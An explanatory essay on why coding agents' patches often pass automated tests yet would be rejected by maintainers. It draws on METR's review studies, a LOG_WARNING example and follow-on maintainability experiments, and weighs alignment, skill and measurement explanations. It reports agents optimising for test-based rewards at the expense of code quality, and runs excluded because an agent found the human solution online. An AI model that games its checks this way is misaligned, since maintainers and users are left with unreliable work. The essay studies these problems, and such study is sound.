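# Coding agents that pass tests but write poor code: an alignment failure, a capability limit or a measurement problem?

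## The gap between passing tests and being accepted, and three ways to read it

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits a code base over many steps to complete a programming task. Developers usually check its work with automated tests, which are short programs that run the code and check that it does what it should. Code can pass all of these tests and still be something a project's maintainers would reject, for instance because it ignores the project's conventions or makes the next change harder than it needed to be. This gap could be a small example of AI systems gaining skill faster than they come to use it for what people want, or it could just mean that the agents, or the benchmarks that score them, are still immature. It also bears on the older question of whether judging a piece of work is easier than producing it.

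### The LOG_WARNING example

In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) at Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, describe a small task that shows how such a gap can arise. It comes from jsonschema, an open-source C++ project that printed warnings from many places in its code. The task was to route them all through one new helper function, LOG_WARNING(). The helper must prefix each message with "warning:" and write it to standard error, the channel that command-line programs use for messages about problems, separate from their ordinary output. It must do this whether or not the user has asked for verbose output.

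Some of the warnings run over several lines. The version that the project's maintainer wants sends all the lines through a single call to the helper. Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by Anthropic, consistently wrote something else: it sent the first line through the helper and the remaining lines directly to standard error, which C++ programmers write as std::cerr. In simplified form:

```cpp
// single call: every line passes through the helper
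LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";

// mixed: only the first line does
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr     << "second line\n";
```

Both versions currently print the same text in the same place. But as Lu and colleagues point out, the mixed version assumes at the call site, where the program issues the warning, that LOG_WARNING() and std::cerr are the same stream. If somebody later wants warnings to go to a log file, editing the helper redirects every warning in the single-call version. In the mixed version, the same edit sends the first line of the message to the file and leaves the rest on the user's screen. Somebody then has to notice the split message, work out the cause and search the code base for other places with the same pattern, a search that the helper is mainly meant to prevent.

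The two versions print the same thing today, so a test of the program's current output cannot tell them apart. The mixed version does harm only if someone later redirects the warnings, and nobody has done that when the tests run. A C++ programmer who reads the two versions side by side can spot the assumption quickly. A special test could also redirect the helper and check where each line ends up, though somebody would have to think of it first. The task's rubric, the written list of criteria the grader uses to judge a patch, makes the single call a blocker, meaning a requirement that a maintainer would refuse to waive. A maintainer of another project might well have accepted the mixed version with a comment.

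### Agents, patches, tests and review

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software called a scaffold, which gives the model tools for opening files, searching, editing and running commands. The scaffold feeds the results back to the model so that it can choose its next step. When the agent finishes, it submits a patch, the set of changes it has made to the code. A patch offered to a project for review is a pull request, and the people who decide which patches enter the project are its maintainers. Most serious projects keep a test suite, a set of tests that developers rerun after each change, partly to catch regressions (things that used to work and no longer do).

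SWE-bench is a benchmark that turns the history of open-source projects into tasks for agents. Its human-checked subset, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 tasks from twelve popular Python projects, and Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, explain how it works. Each task starts from a pull request that maintainers once merged, that is, accepted into the project, together with the issue behind it, usually a bug report. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code base as it stood before the fix. It does not receive the human solution or the tests that came with it. Once the agent has submitted a patch, the grader applies it and runs two sets of tests:

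- fail-to-pass tests, which failed because of the bug and should now succeed;
- pass-to-pass tests, which succeeded before and should go on succeeding.

The patch counts as correct if both sets of tests pass, and nobody reads it. The grader runs only the tests in the files that the original fix changed or added, so a patch can break something elsewhere in the project and still count as correct. Even a project's full test suite may not cover a new bug, which is why Brand and Denain warn that reported scores might be too high. Scores on the Verified subset, which OpenAI released in August 2024, still became a standard figure in announcements of new models, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which recommends a successor.

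A maintainer reviewing a patch reads the changed lines, perhaps tries the code, and either accepts the patch or asks for changes. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has run studies in which maintainers review agents' patches, and it groups their reasons for rejecting them. A patch may fail at its core function, because it does not resolve the issue or has bugs. It may resolve the issue but break other code. Or it may work but be poor code, for example because it is verbose or departs from the project's standards. Tests are meant to catch the first two faults, though they sometimes miss them, and are mostly not meant to catch poor code that works.

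A patch is mergeable if a maintainer would accept it as it stands. The quality gap is the share of an agent's patches that pass the tests minus the share that are mergeable. If an agent submits 100 patches, of which 60 pass and 40 are mergeable, its quality gap is 20 percentage points. If every mergeable patch also passes, then 20 of the 60 passing patches are false positives, which the grader passes but a maintainer would not accept. The gap can narrow either because agents write more mergeable patches or because graders stop passing unacceptable ones. In the second case, the code may not have improved.

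Developers can use test results to train models as well as to score them. A test run ends in a pass or fail that a computer can read, so the result can serve as the reward for an attempt in reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters so that attempts like the rewarded ones become more likely. In the simplest scheme, the reward R is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise, and training raises the expected value of R. The benchmark score is the average of the same quantity over many tasks. Both the reward and the score are forms of outcome feedback, a signal computed from the result at the end of an attempt. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's early code model Codex, suggested that human labellers aided by automated tests could supply a reward of this sort. If the tests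 check only what the program prints, both versions of the LOG_WARNING patch earn R = 1 in the simple scheme, so the reward does not favour either version.

### Capability and alignment

Whether the gap counts as an alignment failure depends heavily on what "alignment" means, which researchers disagree about. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the definitions in use are not all compatible, and that much current safety research uses a behavioural one, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". By that standard, any bad patch is an alignment failure, whatever its cause. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a conception that goes further, in which an AI system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks users give it. Alignment and capability are then nearly the same thing, so it makes little sense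 to ask whether one keeps pace with the other.

Capability is what a system can do when its skill is fully drawn out, and alignment is whether it uses that skill for what its users want. The Codex paper turned this distinction into conditions that experiments can test. A model is capable of a task if it has the capacity to perform it, "possibly latent". Researchers can show this by finding a technique that brings the performance out without adding new ability, such as a better prompt or further training on far less data than the model originally learned from. A model is misaligned if it produces output B where the user would prefer output A, even though it is capable of producing A and of telling when the user wants A from when the user wants B.

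In the LOG_WARNING case, A is the single call and B is the mixed version. The patch counts as misaligned if Claude Opus 4.8 could have written the single call when prompted, say, to keep every line of a warning inside the helper, and could also have told from the task and the surrounding code that the maintainer would want this. If it lacked either ability, the problem is a lack of capability. The patch alone does not show which, since the code would be the same either way.

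*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* acknowledges "various problems and subtleties" with this definition in a footnote. One that matters a good deal for code is that there is no sharp line between bringing out an ability the model already had and teaching it a new one. Further training on a modest number of well-reviewed patches might do either. The paper is also cautious about the word "intent", because it is unclear how far a language model has any. Below, "disposition" means what a model tends to produce when nobody asks for anything in particular, and it implies no motive.

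Code quality depends on both capability and alignment. Writing clean code takes skill, including knowledge of the project's conventions and some sense of which parts of the code are likely to change. A model could have that skill and still lack the disposition to write clean code without a specific request. Researchers have classified code quality under both headings. *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (2026) treats readability and style as matters of alignment and measures them with a second language model that rates each response from 1 to 10. It acknowledges that its criteria are proxies and that nobody has checked them directly against developers' priorities. Lu and colleagues, by contrast, present their benchmark as a measure of a model's "ability" to write maintainable code.

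The choice of heading can change the verdict on the same facts. METR does not claim that agents lack the capability to pass maintainer review, and thinks better prompting and other forms of elicitation (ways of drawing out what a model can already do) would likely resolve many of the remaining problems. Suppose one extra sentence in the prompt fixes the code. Under the Codex definition, the model was capable all along, and its default behaviour was misaligned if it could also have told what the user wanted, whereas many working programmers would say the prompt was incomplete.

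### The three readings

The alignment reading is that the gap comes from what training rewards. If the reward comes from tests, and some problems with the code appear only after the tests have run, then training does nothing to steer the agent away from those problems, however skilled it becomes. On this view, the gap should persist or widen as models improve, and agents should write noticeably better code when asked or trained to do so. Better graders would help if developers trained against them. Using them only to score finished models would make the scores more accurate without improving the code.

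The skill-and-measurement reading attributes the gap to ordinary engineering problems. Either agents do not yet understand large code bases well enough to foresee how the code will change, or graders are too crude to measure its quality. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that flawed evaluations "can give a false understanding of capabilities". People are working on both problems. FrontierCode, for example, grades patches with hidden tests and a rubric written by maintainers, as Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes. If this reading is right, the gap should shrink with each generation of models even if developers do not change the training reward, and as graders improve, passing the tests should come to mean roughly the same as being accepted by a maintainer.

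The evaluation reading treats code review as a test of whether reviewers can judge work more easily than they could do it, a claim on which some proposals for supervising highly capable AI depend. If the claim holds for code quality, people and grading models should catch a flaw like the one in the LOG_WARNING patch with much less effort than it takes to write a good patch, and the gap should close once developers build those judgements into training. If the claim fails, reviewers will miss some of the same flaws that tests miss, and graders modelled on their judgement would miss them too. The measured gap might then close even though reviewers were still accepting code that later proves hard to change.

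All three readings can apply to the same patch. An agent might have learned from test results alone, so that nothing in its training favoured the single call. It might also recognise the hidden assumption in a short file but miss it in a long one. A benchmark that relies on tests would count its patch as correct, and a hurried reviewer might approve it after seeing the right output and a helper function in use. Fixing one of these faults could leave the others in place. A rubric that catches the mixed version does little for an agent that cannot follow the rubric's reasoning, and a more skilled agent may still write the mixed version if nothing in its training or instructions favours the alternative.

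How much each cause contributes to the gap matters for the wider debate over whether alignment keeps pace with capability. The Codex team evaluated alignment to find problems that "will not improve, or may even get more severe, as model capability improves". More capable models would fix a plain lack of skill, but a reward that leaves out part of what users want could be a problem of this kind. Coding is a convenient place to look for the difference because capability is easy to score often and projects keep a record of what happened to their code afterwards. Although a torn warning message does trivial harm, its cause affects what to expect from the next few models. Somebody who thinks the gap is mostly missing skill will expect those models to remove it without any special effort. Somebody who blames the reward will expect them to pass more tests but keep writing the mixed version until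 developers change what they ask or train for.

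## How often maintainers turn down code that passes the tests

The LOG_WARNING patch is a single case. Finding out how common such cases are requires asking people whether they would merge patches that have passed the tests. METR has done this twice, first with a small sample reviewed by its own researchers and then with project maintainers. Both times, a large share of the passing patches were not ready to merge. The size of that share depends on how one interprets the reviewers' inconsistency, and the data are too limited to show whether it is changing.

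### Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues

The first study, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, was prompted by an earlier METR trial in which AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by about 20%, even though models of the time scored well on benchmarks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) repeats that estimate of the slowdown. For the August 2025 study, METR had an agent attempt 18 issues from the trial on its own. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library of about 8 million lines, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing library of about 100,000 lines. The human developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours per issue, with an average of 1.3 hours.

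The agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, in a basic scaffold with tools for files, Python and the command line. METR scored its patches with hidden tests written by the human author of each fix. The agent's average success rate was 38%, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR excluded several runs in which the agent had found the human solution on GitHub.

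The researchers then picked one attempt per issue at random and reviewed 15 of the 18 by hand, skipping three for lack of time. They looked for five kinds of fault and called a patch mergeable only if it had none of them. None of the 15 patches was mergeable, including the four that had passed the tests.

| Fault | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
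| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Major parts lack adequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard (two tasks that needed none left out) | 89% | 75% |
| Problems with formatting, linting (automatic style checks) or types | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Every patch had at least three of these faults. Apart from errors in the core function, the faults were about as common in passing patches as in failing ones. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make a passing patch mergeable, about a third of the time the developers had spent on an issue from start to finish. The estimated average across all 15 patches was 42 minutes. METR describes the estimates as very rough.

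One of the passing patches was for an issue that requested a function to slice a string by grapheme clusters, the units that a reader sees as single characters. An emoji with a skin tone, for example, is one cluster, although the computer stores it as several pieces. The human-written tests for this function were thorough, and the agent's version behaved correctly. But it was longer than the human version, checked the types of its arguments needlessly, and used new code to count clusters when the library already had a function for that. The patch also lacked adequate tests and documentation and had formatting problems. METR estimated that fixing it would take 15 minutes.

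Some of these faults may come from METR's prompt. METR told the agent to check that its solution worked and to include any scripts it had used for testing, but did not ask for documentation or new tests for the project's own suite. The documentation may be missing because the agent could not write it to standard, or only because nobody asked for it. The prompt is less likely to explain the formatting problems, because METR did tell the agent to run any linting steps the project had, and about three-quarters of the patches still had such problems.

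Four passing patches is also a very small sample. If half of all such patches were mergeable, a random sample of four would still include no mergeable patches about one time in 16. The reviewers did not maintain the projects, and they made their time estimates by comparing each patch with the human solution. Both projects are large and strict about tests and documentation, and METR expects that agents might do better where standards are looser. METR also put little effort into elicitation, and it suggests that project-specific prompts with good examples might have closed part of the gap.

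### Maintainers review 296 patches

In METR's second study, from March 2026, four active maintainers reviewed 296 agent patches for 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Two of them maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one maintains the documentation generator Sphinx, and one maintains the testing framework pytest. The patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of five models: the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.

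Each maintainer reviewed patches in GitHub, on a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open. METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch. They either accepted a patch or requested changes, giving a main reason for the request. A "rejection" in this study is therefore a request for changes, which in ordinary work often just leads to another round of review.

For its main results, METR sent the maintainers only patches that had passed the tests, and counted every failing patch as one they would have refused. That could undercount the acceptable patches if the tests sometimes fail good code. So the maintainers also reviewed 31 failing patches, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had failed a valid patch for only one of those issues. METR had not picked the 31 at random, but correcting for the error rate they suggest hardly changed the results.

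The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches, mixed in with the agents' patches. These were the original fixes that the projects had merged, yet the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR treats this rate as the baseline, the highest it would expect good patches to get from these reviewers, and scales the agents' scores to match.

On the scaled figures, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7), a difference that chance alone would almost never produce. METR concludes that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged, even after allowing for the reviewers' inconsistency. The gap appears in all three projects, ranging from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed patches for each of Sphinx and pytest, so those results can't separate the project's standards from the reviewer's own.

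The human fixes in this sample changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the August study, so the two results are not directly comparable. Longer patches can contain more faults, which may partly explain why the earlier reviewers found nothing they could merge.

METR lists several differences between its set-up and real review, some of which helped the agents and some of which hurt them. The maintainers had no continuous integration, the system that runs a project's tests and style checks on every pull request. Contributors normally fix the problems it reports before a maintainer looks, so some of the rejections for style might never have come up. The agents also had one attempt and no feedback, while most human developers revise their work in response to comments. But METR helped the agents by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests, a fault its researchers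 had found in all four of the passing patches in August. The blinding was also imperfect, because a maintainer could have remembered a human fix that the project had already merged, or guessed from a patch's style that an agent had written it.

Because of these conditions, METR does not call the gap a limit on what agents can do. The study measures how often one scaffold, given one try, produces a patch that a maintainer would accept unchanged. That is still the relevant number for anyone who reads a SWE-bench score as the share of real issues an agent can resolve on its own.

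### How a raw gap of 35 points becomes 24

Before scaling, the average gap was 34.9 points, with a standard error of 2.2. Made-up figures close to METR's averages show where the other 11 points go. Suppose an agent submits patches for 100 issues, 58 of them pass the tests, and maintainers accept 23. The raw gap is

58 − 23 = 35 points.

Now bring in the human patches. The projects had merged all of them, yet the maintainers in the study accepted only 68%. If every one of those patches was in fact good enough, these reviewers turn down about a third of good patches. The 23 that they accepted from the agent would then stand for a larger number of good ones:

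23 / 0.68 ≈ 33.8, and 58 − 33.8 = 24.2 points.

The test score stays at 58 because all of the human patches pass the tests, so its baseline is 100%. In general, the scaled gap is p − m/b, where p is the share of agent patches that pass the tests, m is the share of agent patches that maintainers accept, and b is the share of human patches that maintainers accept.

This is exactly right only if reviewers reject good patches at the same rate whoever wrote them, and never accept a bad one. The second condition is doubtful. Suppose reviewers accept one in ten of the bad patches that pass the tests. The number of good patches that fits the data then drops from 33.8 to 29.7. Reviewers would accept 68% of those, or about 20, and a tenth of the other 28.3 passing patches, or about 3, which gives the 23 acceptances. The gap goes back up to about 28 points.

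The first condition could fail in either direction. If the maintainers accepted some of the human fixes because they recognised them, the baseline is too high and the agents' scores should be corrected upward by more. But the refusals of human patches may not all be noise. If standards have risen since the projects merged those patches, for example, the maintainers were right, by today's standards, to ask for changes. Dividing by 0.68 would then compare agents with what projects used to accept, and the raw gap would better reflect what they accept now.

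The baseline also comes from only 47 patches. A standard calculation gives it a 95% range of roughly 55% to 81%, which in the example would put the scaled gap anywhere from 16 to 30 points, substantial even at the low end. METR's confidence intervals leave this uncertainty out, so the standard error of 2.7 makes the result look more precise than it is.

METR has a second measure that depends less on the correction. The maintainers also rated how far each patch had come towards being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. The human patches averaged about 90%, and some 85% of them scored at least 80%, which suggests that many of the refusals were over finishing touches. When METR counted any patch rated above 80% as a success, the agents' scores still came out at about half of what the tests gave them, and the raw gap was 23.8 points without any scaling. Reviewers who disagree about the last details of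 good patches therefore cannot account for the whole difference. (How far reviewers can be trusted at all is a separate matter, which bears on the evaluation reading.)

### Missed bugs and poor code

Better tests could in principle catch a patch that fails at its core function or breaks other code, but they would do little about poor code that works. If most of the gap were missed bugs, the skill-and-measurement reading would explain it simply, and writing more tests would close much of it.

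In METR's March study, maintainers rejected patches for both bugs and poor quality, in proportions that varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more that passed the tests without properly solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 hardly improved on 3.7 Sonnet's acceptance rate, but many patches that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved the quality of the code. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. Damage to other code seems to have been a lesser problem. Simon Ritter of Azul, which makes a Java platform, told the trade publication LeadDev that maintainers rarely gave it as their reason.

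GPT-5 is the most informative case because it passed the tests on 61 of the issues, about as many as Claude Opus 4 (60) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (63), yet METR found it substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality. Evidently, a model can pass tests as well as others do and still write code that maintainers like much less. The comparison cannot show whether GPT-5 was unable to write code in the projects' style or just did not do so by default. It is also only one model, and the scaffold may have suited the others better.

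METR's breakdown counts each rejected patch once, under the main reason for rejection. A patch with both a bug and untidy code may be counted only under the bug, so quality faults are probably more common than rejections for quality. The August review allowed several faults per patch, so it shows how often different faults occur in the same patch.

It also has examples of both bugs and poor code. The hypothesis library generates sample values of a given type, and users can register their own rule for generating them. One issue asked for support for type aliases, new names for existing types. The agent's short fix looked up the underlying type and used its rule, so it ignored any rule that a user had registered for the alias. Two of the human-written tests covered that case and caught the bug.

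In another task, from stdlib-js, the agent wrote a function that calls a given piece of code once for each element of an array. The agent's version returned the array, while the human version returned nothing. The agent's version also skipped empty slots, which the human version did not. The tests checked neither behavior. METR's reviewer could not tell from the issue what the function should return or whether it should skip empty slots, and did not count either difference as an error. Better tests would catch these differences only after someone had decided what the function should do.

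### Is the gap getting wider?

The gap should persist or widen as models improve if the cause is misalignment, and shrink if the causes are limited skill and measurement problems. METR tried to measure the trend by fitting one straight line to the five models' test scores by release date and another to their maintainer scores. The estimates below are in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. A positive change means the test score rose faster.

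| Sample | Average gap | Change in the gap per year |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, scaled | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All five models, raw | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Leading models only, scaled | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only, scaled | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only, scaled | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only, scaled | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The evidence for an average gap is strong in every row, but the trend is much less certain. The main estimate is 9.6 points a year, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 20, and METR calls it weak evidence. Including only models that led the field at release, which excludes GPT-5, lowers the estimate to 4.1 points and triples the standard error. In scikit-learn, the one project with two reviewers, the gap appears to narrow, although that estimate is also noisy.

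The gap in percentage points can also widen simply because more patches pass the tests, even if their quality doesn't decline. Suppose maintainers would always accept 60% of passing patches on the scaled figures, which is about the average that METR's results imply. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on roughly 32% of the issues, so its gap would be 13 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on roughly 66%, so its gap would be 26 points. The two models came out about fifteen months apart, so the gap would have grown by around 11 points a year with no change in the quality of passing code, which is close to METR's figure of 9.6. METR's result doesn't fit well with the idea that each generation of models shrinks the gap, but it doesn't indicate that passing patches are becoming harder to merge.

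METR also converted the scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon based on test results rose with each release, from 4 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 50 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The horizons based on maintainers' judgments were 2, 6, 4, 2 and 8 minutes for the five models in order of release. METR warns that these figures are unstable because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length, and it draws no conclusion from them about the rate of progress.

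*Are LLMs not getting better?*, an Entropic Thoughts blog post that re-analyses the merge rates, argues that models had not improved at programming for over a year. Its author tested three trend lines by using each to predict every model's merge rate from those of the other models. A flat line had the lowest average squared error, at 0.0100, followed by a line with a single step up around the end of 2024 (0.0117) and a steadily rising line (0.0129).

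This check is reasonable, but it is too weak to support the conclusion. With five models, each prediction uses only four points, and a slope fitted to four noisy points will often miss the fifth. The difference in accuracy is also small. In square-root terms, the rising line missed by about 11 percentage points and the flat line by about 10. The flat line also predicted better than the step, although the author thinks a step may really have happened. The series mixes Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models with the larger Opus 4 and a model from another company, so some of the variation may have little to do with time. The re-analysis does show that METR's data cannot establish that merge rates rose after early 2025, but the data cannot establish that progress stopped either. METR's reasons for rejection suggest some improvement, since Claude Opus 4 tended to fail for less serious reasons than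 its predecessor.

Joel Becker, who co-wrote the March study, is less worried about the gap. According to The Decoder, he argues that if AI capabilities double every three to six months, models will soon make up even a tenfold shortfall. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon by the maintainers' standard would have to double between two and three times to match its horizon by the tests, which would take perhaps 8 to 16 months at that rate. This assumes that the maintainers' measure doubles as quickly as the others, which the data leave open. Even if it does, later models could reach that level and still have as wide a gap between their own test scores and merge rates.

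### Evidence on newer models

Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, and coding agents have changed a good deal since. The Entropic Thoughts post mentioned claims of another jump in ability, but pointed out that nobody had measured merge rates for later models as carefully as METR. The closest available result for 2026 is from FrontierCode, where Claude Opus 4.8 led the hardest subset with 13.4%, according to the software vendor Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026). That score cannot be used to extend METR's trend line because the tasks and grading are different.

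Public records on GitHub cover far more patches. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that projects merged 83% of the pull requests from OpenAI's Codex agent, 65% of those from Cursor, 59% from Claude Code, 54% from Devin and 43% from GitHub's Copilot. Most of these rates are well above those in METR's study, where the raw acceptance rate was a third to a half of the test pass rate. But the GitHub rates measure something different, because people choose which jobs to give an agent, can correct its work before anybody merges it, and may be merging it into their own project. The rates also vary with the kind of job, as projects merged 61% of Copilot's documentation changes but 38% of its new features.

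Changes over time in these records are also hard to interpret. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that the merge rate rose from quarter to quarter for pull requests that implement functions. It fell slowly for documentation and dependency updates, and sharply for tests and simulation code. The paper lists several possible explanations for the declines, including stricter review and changing expectations of agents' work. If reviewers have become stricter, merge rates could fall while the code stays the same or improves.

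Some evidence suggests that maintainers now react to the author as well as to the code. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined pull requests that maintainers had flagged as low-quality AI output. Their number rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026, and projects rarely merged them. Maintainers mostly gave no reason, and the reasons they did give ranged from failed builds to "looks AI to me". A merge rate that includes decisions based on suspected AI authorship partly measures how welcome agents are. METR blinded its reviewers to avoid this, and it expects that standards may shift further as agents write and review more code. Repeating its study with current models would also require new blind reviews of human patches, because the 68% baseline may no longer hold.

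## Whether test-passing code costs more to change later

A maintainer who rejects a working patch is partly predicting that the code will cause trouble later. METR's maintainers rejected many such patches, but nobody later changed the code to see whether they were right. Testing this means making a later change and comparing the result with the same change on better code. Experiments along these lines mostly find a modest disadvantage when agents build on agents' code. Records from real projects show no general disadvantage in the first three months after merging, at least on the available measures.

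### The same follow-on issue on human code and agent code

The most direct comparison comes from Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, who built a procedure called CodeThread. It turns a task from a benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified into two steps of work:

1. The researchers delete the bodies of the functions involved, keeping only their names and arguments.
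2. An agent restores the missing code from a description written by a language model. The human version is simply the project's original code.
3. The agent's version has to pass every test that the original code passed. It also has to fail the tests for the benchmark's issue, since otherwise it would have resolved the issue already.
4. The same agent then works on the issue twice, once starting from the human version and once from the agent's version. The benchmark's usual tests decide whether it succeeded.

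Both versions pass the tests when the follow-on issue arrives, so a difference in success should come from who wrote the restored functions. Patel and colleagues tried this with four models on four benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified; SWE-bench Multilingual, from which they kept tasks in seven programming languages; SWE-bench Pro, which has longer edits across several files; and FeatBench, where the tasks are to add new features. The table gives the percentage of follow-on issues that each model resolved, first on human code and then on agent code, for the tasks that all four models share. The percentages imply the task counts for the first three benchmarks, and the paper gives the count for the fourth.

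| Benchmark (shared tasks) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (99) | 71.7 / 66.7 | 62.6 / 61.6 | 65.7 / 62.6 | 74.7 / 68.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (32) | 53.1 / 50.0 | 46.9 / 50.0 | 62.5 / 59.4 | 65.6 / 62.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro (259) | 46.3 / 38.6 | 39.0 / 39.8 | 45.2 / 32.0 | 43.6 / 36.7 |
| FeatBench (16) | 50.0 / 56.2 | 56.2 / 43.8 | 62.5 / 56.2 | 56.2 / 56.2 |

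The models did worse on agent code in 12 of the 16 comparisons. The largest drop was for GLM 4.7, an openly available model from Z.ai, which resolved 45.2% of the SWE-bench Pro issues on human code and 32.0% on agent code. GPT-5 did slightly better on agent code in two benchmarks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in FeatBench. The smaller benchmarks deserve little weight either way, because Claude's advantage in FeatBench comes from one task, GPT-5's 12.5-point drop comes from two, and every difference in SWE-bench Multilingual is one task.

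Each model also attempted each issue only once per version of the code, and an agent may succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next. Across all the tasks, including those that the models do not share, the two attempts had different outcomes in 454 cases. The agent succeeded only on the human code in about 292 of these (64.3%) and only on the agent code in about 162 (35.7%). Luck would produce many such cases but should split them about evenly. The difference of 130 cases, out of roughly 2,500 pairs of attempts, is about 5 percentage points. The cases are not fully independent, because different models attempted many of the same tasks, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for such an uneven split.

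Some of those 5 points may have little to do with how easy the code is to change. People working on the human version wrote the benchmark's tests, so a change that works in the agent's version could still fail a test that expects the original behaviour. The original code is also public, and a model that had seen it and its fix in training would have an advantage on the human version. The screening in step 3 also removed many tasks, and the agents may have written unusually good or bad code for those. On SWE-bench Verified, 186 to 233 of the 441 eligible tasks remained, depending on the model.

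### What made the later change fail

Patel and colleagues used 405 of the 454 cases to look for features of the code that would predict which of the two attempts succeeded. None of the standard measures of complexity and length they tried on the restored code predicted the outcome. These included cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and so rises with every extra "if". But when the agent had changed how a function checks its inputs or handles errors, the odds that only the attempt on human code succeeded were 1.83 times as high (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92).

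An invented example shows how such a change can matter:

```python
# human version: stops with an error if the setting is missing
timeout = settings["timeout"]

# agent version: carries on without a value
timeout = settings.get("timeout")
```

If every test supplies a timeout, both versions pass. Suppose the follow-on issue requires the program to show the user which setting is missing. In the human version, an agent can catch the error that the line already raises. That fix does nothing in the agent version, which raises no error, so the agent first has to notice the silent fallback and remove it.

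This accounts for only some of the failures. All the features together predict the outcome weakly, with a pseudo-R² of 0.069, where 0 means they add nothing. Patel and colleagues also had a language model examine 262 cases in which only the attempt on human code succeeded and the agent's restored code differed in substance from the original. It traced the failing test to that difference in 54 of them, about a fifth. The result for the standard metrics is also inconclusive, because their intervals are wide enough to include moderate effects.

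The descriptions in step 2 may have caused some of the altered error handling. The paper's example description, for a function in the astronomy library Astropy, includes an instruction to raise an error if two inputs are incompatible, but none of its implementation steps includes that check. If those steps follow the original code, an agent that obeyed the whole description would have added a check that the human version lacked.

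In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan (2026) ran a second paired experiment in which agents did a later task twice, once starting from the developers' earlier patches and once from their own earlier changes. Over 1,996 pairs, the agents resolved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks on average when they started from their own changes. The drop appeared in all ten combinations of coding system and model. Pan attributes it mainly to earlier tests that the inherited code already failed, and much less to code that was harder to maintain.

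CodeThread rules out that kind of breakage by discarding agent code that fails the existing tests, and it still finds a gap of similar size. So either agent code that passes really is harder to change, or the human version's built-in advantages account for much of the gap. In both experiments, wrong behaviour matters more than untidiness, whether the behaviour is untested or makes an existing test fail.

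*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) gave agents the same tasks in cleaner and messier versions of the same code. Across six pairs of code bases and 33 tasks, cleaner code did not change whether agents finished, but they left a smaller footprint when working in it. With so few tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a 5-point difference in completion rate.

### Agents that keep extending their own code

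CodeThread tests only one later change, and the harm from a poor design might appear only after several. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs from scratch and then extend them repeatedly. The benchmark has 36 problems with a total of 196 checkpoints, and each checkpoint adds requirements. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. Later checkpoints add other programming languages, searches by code structure and automatic fixes. The requirements describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent has to choose the internal design itself. At each checkpoint it receives its previous code but not its previous conversation, and it never sees the tests.

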